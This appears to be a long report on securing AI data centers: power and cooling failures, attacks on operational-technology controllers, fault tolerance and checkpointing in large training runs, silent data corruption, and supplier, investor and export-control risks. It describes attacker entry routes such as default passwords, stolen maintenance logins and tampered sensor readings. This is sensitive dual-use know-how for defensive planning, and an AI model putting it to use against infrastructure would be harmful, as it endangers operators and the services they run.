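The backup batteries shared a floor with the computers they were meant to keep running, so one mistake destroyed both. Lithium battery fires are hard to extinguish and can reignite, so the batteries belong in a separate room with its own fire barriers and ventilation. Moving old batteries also requires a written procedure, qualified workers and someone who checks that the power is off. The Korean managers had recognised the danger of the layout, and the accident happened while they were correcting it.

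Two months later, on the evening of 27 November, several cooling units failed at a data center in Aurora, near Chicago, where CME Group rents space from the operator CyrusOne. CME runs the world's largest exchange for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. The failure stopped trading in contracts on shares, government bonds, currencies and oil for more than ten hours.

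CyrusOne traced the failure to staff and contractors who had not followed the procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather. Spare units did not prevent the outage, because the same mistake affected the whole cooling plant. CME had a backup data center near New York but decided not to switch to it, because the first reports suggested the problem would not last long.

CME's decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because moving an exchange carries its own risks and CME had to rely on what its landlord knew. It is better to set a rule in advance, for example that the tenant moves if the temperature is still rising after 30 minutes. The contract should also give the tenant direct access to temperature readings, so that the decision doesn't depend on the landlord's reports.

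### Attacks on the control systems

An attacker could cause similar failures through the operational technology (OT) that runs the power, cooling, fire suppression and doors. Someone with access could stop pumps, open electrical switches or set off the fire suppression. Changing a temperature reading might do as much harm, because the staff or the software would respond to a problem that doesn't exist. A small change could go unnoticed for months if it only made the accelerators run a little slower.

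Attackers usually get in by finding a controller on the internet with its original password, stealing a maintenance company's login, or crossing over from the office network. Many controllers carry out any command they receive, because their designers assumed that only trusted staff could connect. Owners keep this equipment for 15 or 20 years and rarely update it, since an update may require stopping the cooling.

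Attacks on similar equipment have caused physical harm. In January 2024, attackers tampered with heating controllers in Lviv, Ukraine, leaving more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in freezing weather. In 2022, CISA warned that attackers were getting into internet-connected UPS devices, often through default passwords, but it did not say that they had reached large data centers.

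Hackers working for the Chinese state have been inside other American infrastructure for years. *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure*, Krejsa's (2025) testimony to Congress, describes Volt Typhoon, which has apparently been active on US systems since 2021. The group logs in with stolen but valid accounts, which makes it hard to distinguish from staff. US officials believe China wants to be able to disrupt services in a crisis. An attack on the grid could stop a data center without touching its own controls, and Krejsa said that only 10–20% of the US electricity system is under federal cybersecurity oversight.

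There is weak evidence that attackers have reached the operational technology (OT) of data centers, and there seems to be no well-documented public case of an intruder damaging an AI data center through its power or cooling controls. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies have little reason to publish such cases, and an attack may look like a breakdown if nobody records the commands sent to the pumps. On present evidence, operators should rate human error as far more likely than an attack, but they should still prepare for an attack because it could cause the same failure in every hall at once. Several of the defences against an attack also protect against human error.

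### Defending OT

NIST SP 800-82 is a detailed guide to operational technology (OT) security. An operator could begin with an inventory of every controller, its software version, its network connections and the person responsible for it. Staff should check the inventory against the actual equipment, because contractors often leave behind a modem or wireless link they used during construction.

The control network should be separate from the office network and from the computers that run AI models. Some data has to cross between them, because the cooling system may need to respond to the accelerators' workload. The safest arrangement lets the AI systems read temperatures but not send commands. If they must send commands, a gateway can accept only a few kinds of command and reject any value outside a safe range.

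Maintenance companies often want a permanent remote connection, which an attacker could use at any time. The operator can instead turn the connection on only for booked jobs, require a physical security key and record each session. No technician's login should give access to the controls of every hall. If both halves of a 2N system come from the same supplier, the operator should update one half and watch it for a few weeks before updating the other. A later section covers foreign-made power and control equipment.

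Staff also need to be able to run the plant by hand, which requires labelled valves, printed instructions and enough trained people on every shift. They should practise at least once a year with the control screens switched off. Staff can't reach a valve within 64 seconds, so manual operation helps only if the equipment behaves safely in the first few minutes.

| Equipment | Safe behaviour when it loses contact with its controller |
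|---|---|
| Coolant valves | Stay open unless a local sensor detects a leak |
| Pumps | Keep running at a fixed speed |
| Generators | Start when their own sensors detect a loss of power |
| Fire suppression | Works from its own detectors and ignores the network |
| Doors | Let people out but stay locked from the outside |
| Accelerators | Slow down, then switch off, using their own temperature sensors |

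These defaults need testing because one can undermine another. A valve that stays open keeps the chips cool but also feeds an undetected leak. Before the hall opens, the operator can test one rack at a time by disconnecting the rack's controller under full load and measuring how long the chips stay within their limits.

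## Keeping training and inference running when hardware fails

Even with steady power and cooling, a large training run stops several times a day because a chip, a memory module or a cable fails. Operators can't prevent most of these failures, so they save the run's progress often and restart quickly. An inference service can usually send requests to another machine, as long as that machine doesn't depend on the failed part.

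### Why reliable parts make an unreliable cluster

If a job needs *N* parts to work at once, and each runs for an average time *m* before it fails, the average time between failures is *m*/*N*. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on network software for training, gives the example of a cable that lasts five years on average. In a cluster with 100,000 of these cables, one fails about every 26 minutes.

Measurements roughly follow this rule. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) found that jobs on Meta's research clusters averaged 47.7 days between failures on 8 GPUs and 7.9 hours on 1,024 GPUs. The larger jobs used 128 times as many GPUs and failed about 145 times as often.

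*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that training of the largest Llama 3 model stopped 466 times over 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. Staff had planned 47 of these stops. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Software handled nearly all of the stops, and only three required significant manual work. The run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

Meta later described a run on about 32,000 GPUs in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The table compares the causes of unexpected stops, with shares calculated from the counts in each paper.

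| Cause | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | Later run, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on the server's internal connections | Not listed separately | 122 (18%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%), including other numerical errors |
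| Other | 72 (17%) | 188 (28%) |

The later run had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3 (assuming eight GPUs per server). By then, Meta had fixed specific faults and was removing malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. A few bad servers can cause a large share of failures. On the research clusters, staff found 40 servers that kept failing, and removing such servers cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14% to 4%.

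New hardware tends to be less reliable. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of early-life accelerators. Over five months, the longest time that a job on up to 2,048 of them ran without failing rose from 24 hours to 80. Operators should therefore expect more failures at first after each hardware upgrade.

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, although the rate in their smaller run would imply one about every 50 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of 30 minutes for the same number of GPUs. The 504-GPU cluster in that study had 17 failures in 55 days, a slightly higher rate per GPU than in Llama 3's training.

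### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Let *s* be the time one save takes, *T* the interval between saves and *M* the average time between failures. Saving takes up a fraction *s*/*T* of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval, so it costs *T*/2 of repeated work once every *M*, a fraction *T*/(2*M*). The total loss is:

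*s*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The total is smallest when the two parts are equal, so the best interval is √(2*sM*) and the loss at that interval is √(2*s*/*M*). *Revisiting Reliability* gives the same formula for the interval and credits it to Young and Daly. The table applies it to a save that takes ten seconds.

| | 16,384 accelerators, Llama 3 failure rate | 50,000 accelerators, same rate per accelerator |
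|---|---|---|
| Average time between failures | 3.1 hours | 61 minutes |
| Best interval between saves | 7.9 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Time lost to saving and repeated work | 4.2% | 7.4% |
| Further loss if each restart takes ten minutes | 5.4% | 16.4% |

The formula assumes that failures occur randomly at a steady rate, that each one stops the whole run, and that the software detects it immediately. It also assumes that training pauses during every save and that the interval between saves is much shorter than the time between failures. The right-hand column assumes that the larger cluster can still save in ten seconds. Small errors in these assumptions matter little, because even doubling the best interval at 50,000 accelerators raises the loss only from 7.4% to about 9%.

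At the hypothetical site from the risk register, where a day of computing is worth $3.6 million, ten-minute restarts would cost about $590,000 a day, compared with about $270,000 for saving checkpoints and repeating lost work.

Newer software hardly pauses training to save. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a common method stopped 16,384 GPUs for 13 seconds per save, while ByteDance's system copied the data in the background and stopped them for 0.02 seconds. With a pause that short, the formula gives 12 seconds between saves at 50,000 accelerators. One training step took about 20 seconds in Meta's largest tests, so the operator may as well save after every step. ByteDance does this, and it slows training by less than 0.9%.

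### Restarting faster

A run can't restart until the software detects the failure. Wan and colleagues check the GPUs every 10 seconds and the network every 30, whereas standard training software may wait ten minutes before treating an unresponsive machine as failed. Parts that slow down without failing are harder to find, because every other GPU waits for them and the whole job looks slow. Meta's tool looks for the machine that the others are waiting for. In about 1,500 deliberately induced failures that made jobs hang, it identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time.

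ByteDance prioritizes restarting quickly over diagnosing faults precisely. If its software can't tell which machine is at fault, it removes a group of about eight, restarts the run and tests the removed machines later. This leaves a few healthy machines idle for a while but lets thousands of others resume.

ByteDance replaces the removed machines with spare servers that have already passed their tests and loaded the software. It uses past failure rates to estimate how many servers might fail together and keeps enough spares for 99% of cases, which came to four for a job on 1,024 servers. The invented site would have about 24 failures a day at the Llama 3 rate. If each failure disabled a server with eight accelerators, 36 spares would cover a day's failures on about 99 days in 100, even with no repairs that day. Keeping those spares idle would cost about $21,000 a day, far less than the slow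 restarts.

The new server also needs the latest checkpoint. Fetching it from central storage can be slow, so each ByteDance server keeps a copy of its part of the checkpoint in its own memory and another in the memory of a server in a different group. These copies contain pieces of the model and need the same protection as other checkpoints. A power cut could erase every copy at once at a site without a UPS for its GPUs, so the site still has to write checkpoints regularly to storage that keeps its data without power.

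At the largest scale, even a fast restart of the whole run takes too long. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting about 98,000 GPUs took 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that would leave only 44% of the time for training. They instead divided the GPUs into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When one group fails, the other 11 continue training. The failed group copies the current model from a healthy one, rejoins, and later works through the data it missed.

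This cut the complete stop from 10 minutes to 3. The other 11 groups keep working during the remaining 7 minutes of the repair, so useful time rises to (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18, or 80%. The software that smooths the site's power demand caused 45 seconds of the stop, and Meta has since found a way to avoid that. The full-scale test was short and ran only once. Longer tests with small models on 256 GPUs showed no lasting harm to the model, but this may not hold for a model with trillions of weights.

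Google uses a similar method. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that a local failure delayed training by tens of seconds instead of at least ten minutes, and that training continued at about 97% of full speed during the repair. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that the run spent 93% of its total time on useful training, compared with 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. ByteDance reports up to 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Companies define useful time differently and may prefer to publish their better runs, but keeping lost time to 3–7% seems achievable on clusters of this size.

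### Silent data corruption

All these methods depend on noticing the failure, but a chip that silently corrupts data reports no error. Meta traced one case to 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, that had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. In the 32,000-GPU run, numerical errors of this kind stopped training 37 times, all on the same seven servers. Some of the investigations took days.

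*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the best measurement of how often this happens. A detection system at ByteDance found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one incident per 1.9 million. The six cases in Llama 3's training work out to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but Meta may have missed some, since most of the ByteDance incidents set off no alarm in the training software. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

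At ByteDance's rate, the hypothetical site would have about 225 incidents a year, so the register's 10% chance of losing five days to a defective chip is realistic only if staff catch nearly all of those incidents early.

Testing chips before use is not enough. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that only a quarter of the faults appeared before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. Standard tests missed more than 60% of these GPUs, although Wan and colleagues, also at ByteDance, found that NVIDIA's tool missed 30% of defective GPUs. Meta (2025) tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, so a bad chip could still be in use for weeks.

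Operators can also check the calculations during training, which mostly consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. The software can add up each row of the result and compare the total with a separate calculation of the same sum. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, this check takes a few hundred million operations, compared with a trillion for the multiplication. Ordinary rounding can cause false alarms, so Lei and colleagues calculate the sums more precisely and repeat suspicious calculations when the GPU is idle. Their system slowed training by 0.86%.

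Another method is to run the same step twice on different machines and compare the results bit by bit. ByteDance uses this to find the faulty machine. For example, it can divide 24 machines into six groups of four, run the test, then divide them into six different groups and run it again. The faulty machine is the one in the failing group both times. In its work on AMD chips, Meta compares the GPUs within one server and removes the server if one GPU's result differs from all the others (*Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, 2026).

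False alarms are common but waste little computing time if the software repeats only one step. Google repeated about 0.25% of the steps in its Gemini 2.5 run because it suspected corruption, and 6% of those cases turned out to be real corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) found that recalculating the latest step was an effective remedy. If nobody notices the corruption for days, the operator needs a checkpoint from before the error, so it should keep some older ones.

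### Telling a defect from sabotage

A saboteur could produce the same symptoms. The GPUBreach team destroyed a model's accuracy by changing one instruction, and a subtler change could make a training run slightly worse for months. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers usually suspect a software bug first and may spend weeks looking for one before they consider the hardware. They would probably take even longer to suspect sabotage.

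Staff can narrow down the cause by repeating the failed step with the same data and software.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The error appears on every machine | A bug or tampering in the software or data |
| The error stays with one GPU after staff reinstall its firmware from a trusted copy | A defective chip, or much less probably an altered one |
| The error stops after the reinstallation | Damaged or altered firmware |
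| The error never returns | Unknown |

The last result is common. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU they knew was faulty, and only one run went wrong. Some of the GPUs Zheng and colleagues studied failed as rarely as once in 100 million repeats. An error that stops after the firmware is reinstalled may therefore have stopped by chance, and a patient saboteur could make tampering look just as random.

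An operator should still suspect a hardware defect first. Every case that Lei and colleagues detected came from a GPU fault that recurred on the same device. But they were looking for faulty GPUs, so their results are weak evidence about how common sabotage is. An operator should involve its security team if the same error appears on several machines at once, if someone recently had unusual access to them, or if a checkpoint's signature is wrong. It should also preserve the suspect GPU and its logs before returning anything to the manufacturer.

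Repeating a step exactly requires software that always gives the same output for the same input. Zheng and colleagues measured no meaningful loss of speed from using such software, and it cut debugging time by 70%. This makes it one of the lowest-overhead safeguards against both defects and sabotage.

### Keeping inference running

Hardware failures do much less harm to inference than to training. Suppose a service runs 100 copies of a model on 72 GPUs each. At the failure rate from Llama 3's training, about 3.4 copies would fail per day. If each took an hour to recover, the service would lose 0.14% of its capacity on average.

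The service needs some spare machines because repairs can be slow. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report that hardware fails at a rate of 2–5% a month and that many repairs require the manufacturer. If repairs take two weeks, about 1–2.5% of the machines will be out of service at any time.

Losing a whole site is a bigger problem, and operators need spare capacity at other sites to recover from it. Those sites should already have the machines running and the model loaded. They also need everything else the service uses, such as user logins, network addresses and the keys that decrypt the weights. An operator can easily overlook one of these until it fails.

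### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, customers lost access to Amazon's DynamoDB database service in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the software that updates DynamoDB's entry in the domain name system (DNS), which translates domain names into network addresses.

For reliability, AWS ran three copies of the program that updates these addresses. One copy fell far behind, while another applied the newest list and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then replaced the new list with an old one, which the other copy deleted. This left no addresses in place, and the software could not repair the problem. Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours.

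By then the problem had spread to Amazon's system for managing its physical servers, which relied on DynamoDB to keep track of them. When the database returned, so many servers tried to check in at once that the system could not keep up. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers had to slow incoming requests and restart parts of the system. Network settings for new servers were then delayed, which caused automatic health checks to remove healthy equipment from service. The disruption lasted about 14.5 hours according to AWS and over 15 according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), which lists Slack and Snapchat among the services affected.

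Servers already running stayed up, but customers had trouble starting new ones for about 14 hours. A company that planned to start its backup servers in that region after a failure would have had no backup. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies.

Some services depended on systems in another region. Certain customers could not sign in to AWS's control panel outside Virginia, and one data analysis service rejected some users in every region because it looked up their permissions in Virginia. AWS's support system switched to another region as planned, but received wrong account data and blocked legitimate customers.

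InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage started a debate about using several regions or leaving the public cloud. Leaving would not by itself solve the problem, because a company's own systems can have the same kind of hidden dependencies. A better first step is to block a backup site's connections to the main site for an hour and see what stops working. The test should include signing in, starting a server and decrypting the weights.

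### Setting recovery objectives

A recovery time objective is the longest a service may be down. A recovery point objective is the most work or data it may lose, measured in time. For example, a site that saves its work every 30 minutes can't meet a recovery point objective shorter than 30 minutes. The table gives possible objectives for the invented training site and for an inference service that runs at several sites.

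| Event | Training: recovery time | Training: work lost | Inference: recovery time | Inference: data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server fails | 3 minutes | One step | 10 seconds | Answers in progress |
| The site loses power | 1 hour after power returns | 30 minutes | 5 minutes, at another site | 1 minute of users' data |
| Staff find silent corruption | 4 hours | 1 day | 10 minutes | Wrong answers already sent |
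| Fire destroys the site | Several months | 1 week | 5 minutes, at another site | 1 minute of users' data |

Losing half an hour of work costs the training site $75,000, which is tolerable for an occasional power cut. Losing a week of work in a fire would cost $25 million, but fires are rare. If the chance of losing the site's storage is 0.1% a year, sending a copy off-site every day instead of every week saves only about $22,000 a year in expected losses. In a war zone, where the chance might be 5%, it saves about $1.1 million a year.

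The limit on outbound data also affects this choice. A full checkpoint contains the training software's working data as well as the weights. Wan and colleagues note that a common training method needs six times as much memory for this data as for the weights, so a model with two terabytes of weights would have a checkpoint of about 14 terabytes. Sending that at 100 megabits per second takes 13 days. Sending a copy every week needs 185 megabits per second, and every day needs 1.3 gigabits per second. The operator could set up a separate encrypted link for this, or have two people take encrypted drives to the second site once a week.

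For inference, the five-minute objective is realistic only if the other sites have enough machines running and users' computers get the new address quickly. In the Amazon outage, some computers kept using stored DNS information for up to 15 minutes after the correction. An operator that redirects users through DNS therefore has to make its stored addresses expire well within five minutes.

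## Managing suppliers, investors and tenants

An operator buys machines from suppliers, raises money from investors and rents out space or computing capacity to tenants. Any of them may gain some control over the site or knowledge of it. A supplier can send a faulty update, an investor can ask for the floor plans, and a tenant can be a front for somebody else. The operator can limit these risks most easily before it signs a contract.

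### How to buy equipment

NTIA's 2024 questions covered counterfeit parts and vendor audits, but operators have published few details of their practices. The steps below are one workable procedure, using the example of an operator buying coolant distribution units, each with a controller that runs the pumps for a row of racks.

1. Trace the product. WilmerHale advises developers to find out where equipment and its firmware are designed, made, assembled, programmed, updated and serviced. A unit assembled in Texas might contain a controller from one country and receive its updates from another.
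2. Vet the owners. The operator should identify who ultimately controls each vendor, and check again if someone buys the company.
3. Demand component lists. A software bill of materials names every program and library in the product, with its version, and a hardware bill of materials does the same for chips and boards. When researchers publish a flaw in a library, staff can search the lists and find the affected machines in minutes. A list won't reveal a part that the vendor has hidden or doesn't know about.
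4. Inspect on arrival. Staff compare serial numbers with the maker's records, check the firmware against a trusted copy, and open a few units to look for parts that are not on the list, such as a radio.
5. Control updates and remote service. The contract should bind the vendor to the operator's existing rules for its control systems, such as staged updates and remote connections only for booked jobs.
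6. Plan for replacement. The contract should state how long the vendor will supply security updates and spare parts, and the operator should budget to replace the unit before that date.

Inspecting a sample works better against careless suppliers than against spies. If 100 units in a shipment of 10,000 are counterfeit, opening 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a spy has altered only ten, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector still has to recognise the alteration.

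A valid signature doesn't guarantee that an update is safe either. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates that the software company SolarWinds then signed and sent to thousands of customers. Testing an update for a few weeks might expose such code, but it also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer. Guo and Tomlinson report that the time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack has shrunk greatly since 2018. An operator could therefore install urgent fixes within days on systems that outsiders can reach, and wait longer to update isolated pump controllers.

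Software and models need the same checks. The malicious torchtriton package had the same name as a genuine part of PyTorch, and Smith and Ingram explain that the installation tool installed the public library's copy instead of PyTorch's own. An operator can prevent this by letting its machines install software only from an internal library of approved versions. Smith and Ingram also recommend testing outside models on an isolated machine. Malicious models were still appearing on Hugging Face in early 2025, a year after the first large discovery, despite new safeguards.

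NIST has a general guide to supplier risk, SP 800-161, which some federal contracts already require, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

### Few sellers and long waits

All these steps assume the seller wants the business enough to cooperate. But buyers of accelerators, large transformers and some network parts often compete for the next delivery. Guo and Tomlinson describe the AI hardware supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured, partly because demand has shortened the time between product generations.

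Optical transceivers are small modules that turn electrical signals into light at each end of a fiber, and some data centers need millions of them. *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites estimates that Chinese companies supply nearly two thirds of the world's transceivers and are seven of the top ten suppliers. *Microsoft opposes proposed US ban on Chinese data centre components* (Kitson, 2026) reports that American makers such as Lumentum and Coherent have comparable products but too little capacity to replace the Chinese suppliers.

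At the hypothetical site with 50,000 accelerators, rejecting a suspicious shipment of transceivers and waiting 30 days for another would leave $108 million of computing time unused. A manager who knows this will be tempted to accept the shipment.

The operator can improve its position with suppliers by ordering early enough to inspect parts before the accelerators arrive. It can also choose network designs that accept transceivers from several makers, keep spares from a second maker, and join other buyers in demanding component lists. These steps don't help much with accelerators, because switching to another maker's chips can mean rewriting software and rebuilding racks. If a supplier refuses to disclose what is in a product and no alternative exists, the operator should treat the product as untrusted and restrict which systems the product can communicate with.

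### What investigators have found in foreign-made equipment

Counterfeiting is well documented. In 2024, a US court sentenced a Florida man to six and a half years in prison for selling fake Cisco network equipment. Much of it came from China, and some reached hospitals and the military. He sold it for profit, and it often failed.

The evidence for deliberate back doors is much weaker. In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. In 2025, two unnamed people told Reuters that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese power inverters and batteries. Inverters turn the direct current from batteries and solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. The report named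 no manufacturer, and an undocumented communication device could be meant for spying or could be a maintenance feature missing from the manual.

A hostile government could also do harm without a hidden part. If a manufacturer can update a controller remotely, a government that controls the manufacturer could order it to send a harmful update. This is the best argument for caution about Chinese equipment, though it is only about what could happen.

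Focusing on where equipment was made can also distract from simpler weaknesses. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon hid its attacks behind hundreds of hijacked routers in American homes and small offices. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. WilmerHale describes an attack in October 2026 on refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, which raised temperatures until shops had to throw food away. Any operator with networked cooling could face a similar attack, wherever the controllers were made.

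### American restrictions on equipment

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them, and that listed equipment cannot get it. Models that already have authorization stay legal, but a new version needs its own authorization. An operator can therefore keep the equipment it has installed but may later be unable to buy the next version.

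The FCC used to list particular companies. Since December 2025 it has also listed whole categories of foreign-produced goods.

| Equipment | Status in early December 2026 | Possible use at an AI site |
|---|---|---|
| Home routers | Listed in March | Site offices, administrators' homes |
| Grid-connected power inverters with remote communication | Listed in July, narrowed in August | Batteries or solar panels that can feed the grid |
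| Mobile robots over 4.4 pounds | Listed in July | Security patrols, inspections |
| Optical transceivers | Not listed; FCC considering a ban on new Chinese models | Most links between racks |

The July rule on robots and inverters covers products from every foreign country, although Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026) describes it as a ban on Chinese ones. A German inverter could be on the list too. To count as domestic, a product generally has to be made in the United States with domestic parts worth more than 65% of its cost, with an exception for off-the-shelf goods. Makers can apply for an exemption.

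In August the FCC lifted its Covered List restrictions on inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit. *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) calls this a reversal of the broad July restrictions. The remaining definition covers inverters that work in parallel with the grid and sometimes send power to it. A UPS that only feeds the site's own computers probably falls outside this definition, but a large battery that sells power back to the grid may fall within it.

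The rules on transceivers are unsettled. Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) reported in August that the FCC wanted to bar new Chinese models to prevent data theft, malware and disruption. Kwon writes in a Korean news report, *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (2026), that the FCC completed a separate set of equipment rules in September that excluded transceivers. Kitson writes that the ban was still under consideration in November and that Microsoft was lobbying against it. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, warned that accelerators companies had already bought would sit unused under a ban.

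The FCC could limit the ban to transceivers that carry 3.2 terabits per second, which few sites will use before 2029. That seems a sensible compromise, since it would give American makers time to expand. The immediate danger is also limited if the operator has isolated its accelerator network. A malicious transceiver there could not easily send data out of the building, though it could still corrupt or stop the traffic.

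Other measures have stalled or met resistance. The Commerce Department drafted restrictions on selling Chinese equipment to US data centers, but the administration shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonizing Beijing (Shah and Feldman, *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, 2026). In June, a senior Army official criticized two proposals in Congress to limit Chinese equipment in defense data centers, because American industry does not yet make some of the parts (Bloomberg Government, *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push*, 2026). Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components*, however, describes a plan to ban the parts inside listed products as well, which would make accurate component lists much more valuable.

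### Foreign investors and land

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell. In 2024, the government forced the closure of a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming.

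CFIUS can review small foreign stakes as well as takeovers if the business handles critical technology, certain infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and the investor gets a board seat or access to nonpublic technical information. It can also review some land deals because of their location, such as near a listed military site or in certain ports. Perkins Coie's *National Security & Cross-Border Risk Checklist* (2026) therefore advises developers to assess the location separately from the ownership.

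A full review can take 105 days, or longer if the parties withdraw and refile, so the construction schedule should allow for it. Compute Law Blog reports that the largest penalty so far is $60 million, announced in 2024, and that the government first went to court to enforce a divestment order in February 2026. An operator can reduce the risk by offering foreign investors a share of the profits but no board seats and no access to floor plans or security test results.

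### Access to data and chips

The Justice Department's Data Security Program, in force since April 2025, limits access to large collections of Americans' sensitive data by people and companies linked to six countries, including China and Russia. It covers health data, for example, when a collection includes more than 10,000 people. The program bans some transactions and allows others, including many contracts with suppliers, employees and investors, only with specified security measures. It applies even if the data is encrypted.

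Suppose an operator hires an overseas company to run its storage at night, and a Chinese firm owns half of that company. If a tenant keeps the health records of 50,000 Americans in that storage, the contract probably falls under the rule. The operator may not know what the tenant stores, so it should ask each tenant to declare such data and each contractor to disclose its owners.

US export controls cover advanced accelerators, the servers that contain them and some related technology. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) traces the current rules to October 2022. The rules still apply after American chips leave the country, so an operator abroad may need a license to sell or move old servers. The operator should keep a list of accelerators by serial number and check it against what is in the racks, especially after repairs.

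US rules are clearer about where chips may be sent than about who may use them remotely. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned cloud providers that they may need a license if they know that a customer based in China will train models for weapons or military intelligence. A rule proposed in 2024 would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers, much as banks do, but Shah and Feldman call the proposal "effectively dead". Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) argues that the government still expects data centers to investigate their customers in proportion to the risk.

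Before renting out a large cluster, an operator can ask who ultimately owns the customer, where the parent company is based, who will log in and what the customer plans to train. The operator should ask more questions if a new company with no website wants 2,000 GPUs and pays through an unrelated firm. The checks should continue after the sale, because the customer could resell the capacity. These checks will stop careless buyers and crude front companies, but a well-prepared front company can give convincing answers.

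### Who answers for what

In the table below, the tenant is an AI developer that either leases space for its own machines or rents capacity from a cloud provider. In the last column, the developer owns everything. The table shows a typical division, but individual contracts vary.

| | Leased space | Rented cloud capacity | Wholly owned site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Landlord; tenant for its own cage or racks | Cloud provider or its landlord | Developer |
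| Power | Landlord up to the rack; tenant inside it | Cloud provider or its landlord | Developer, from the grid connection inward |
| Firmware | Tenant for servers; landlord for building controls | Cloud provider | Developer |
| Operating system | Tenant | Provider for the host; tenant for its virtual machines or bare-metal servers | Developer |
| Weights | Tenant | Tenant for permissions and keys; provider for storage and hardware | Developer |
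| User data | Tenant | Tenant for permissions and use; provider for storage and hardware | Developer |

Problems tend to arise where one party's equipment meets another's. In a leased hall with liquid cooling, the landlord may supply the water loop while the tenant owns the cold plates on the chips. If the plates clog, each can blame the other. The contract should set limits for temperature, flow and water quality at the point where the pipes meet, and both parties should be able to read the instruments there.

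A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI and data center development* notes that operators cannot pass their resilience and reporting obligations, such as those under the EU's NIS2, on to tenants. A tenant can agree by contract to help and to pay for damage, but the regulator will still hold the operator responsible.

Tenants may also be at risk from other tenants. Shah and Feldman warn that an American developer may be training models one rack away from a Chinese company, in a building where short-term contractors swap servers all the time. Landlords rarely reveal who the other tenants are. The article gives no example of a tenant tampering with a neighbor's AI hardware, so the risk is plausible but hard to measure. A developer with valuable model weights can reduce it by renting a whole hall, or at least by asking the landlord to disclose new tenants.

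### The three-way trust problem

Suppose a hospital sends patient records to a developer's model running on an operator's machines. The hospital then faces the trust dilemma from the first section over its records, the developer over the model's weights, and the operator over its machines. Guo and Tomlinson add that a malicious tenant might strain the power and cooling.

The dilemma is hard to resolve because each party could protect itself best by watching the others. If the operator inspects every program, it may see the developer's model weights and the patient records. If confidential computing hides both, the operator has to judge the work by its network connections and power use. The developer may want to log prompts to catch people trying to imitate its model, but those logs would contain patient records. Attestation can prove which software is running, but it doesn't determine who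 should pay for a breach or how soon the other parties should be told.

Contracts have to cover the risks that technical controls don't address. An incident clause should define an incident and set a deadline for each party to report it. If a supplier, a landlord and a cloud provider, one after another, each take the 24 hours their contracts allow, the developer may not hear for three days. Requiring each to send a first warning within four hours, even with few details, would cut that to 12 hours.

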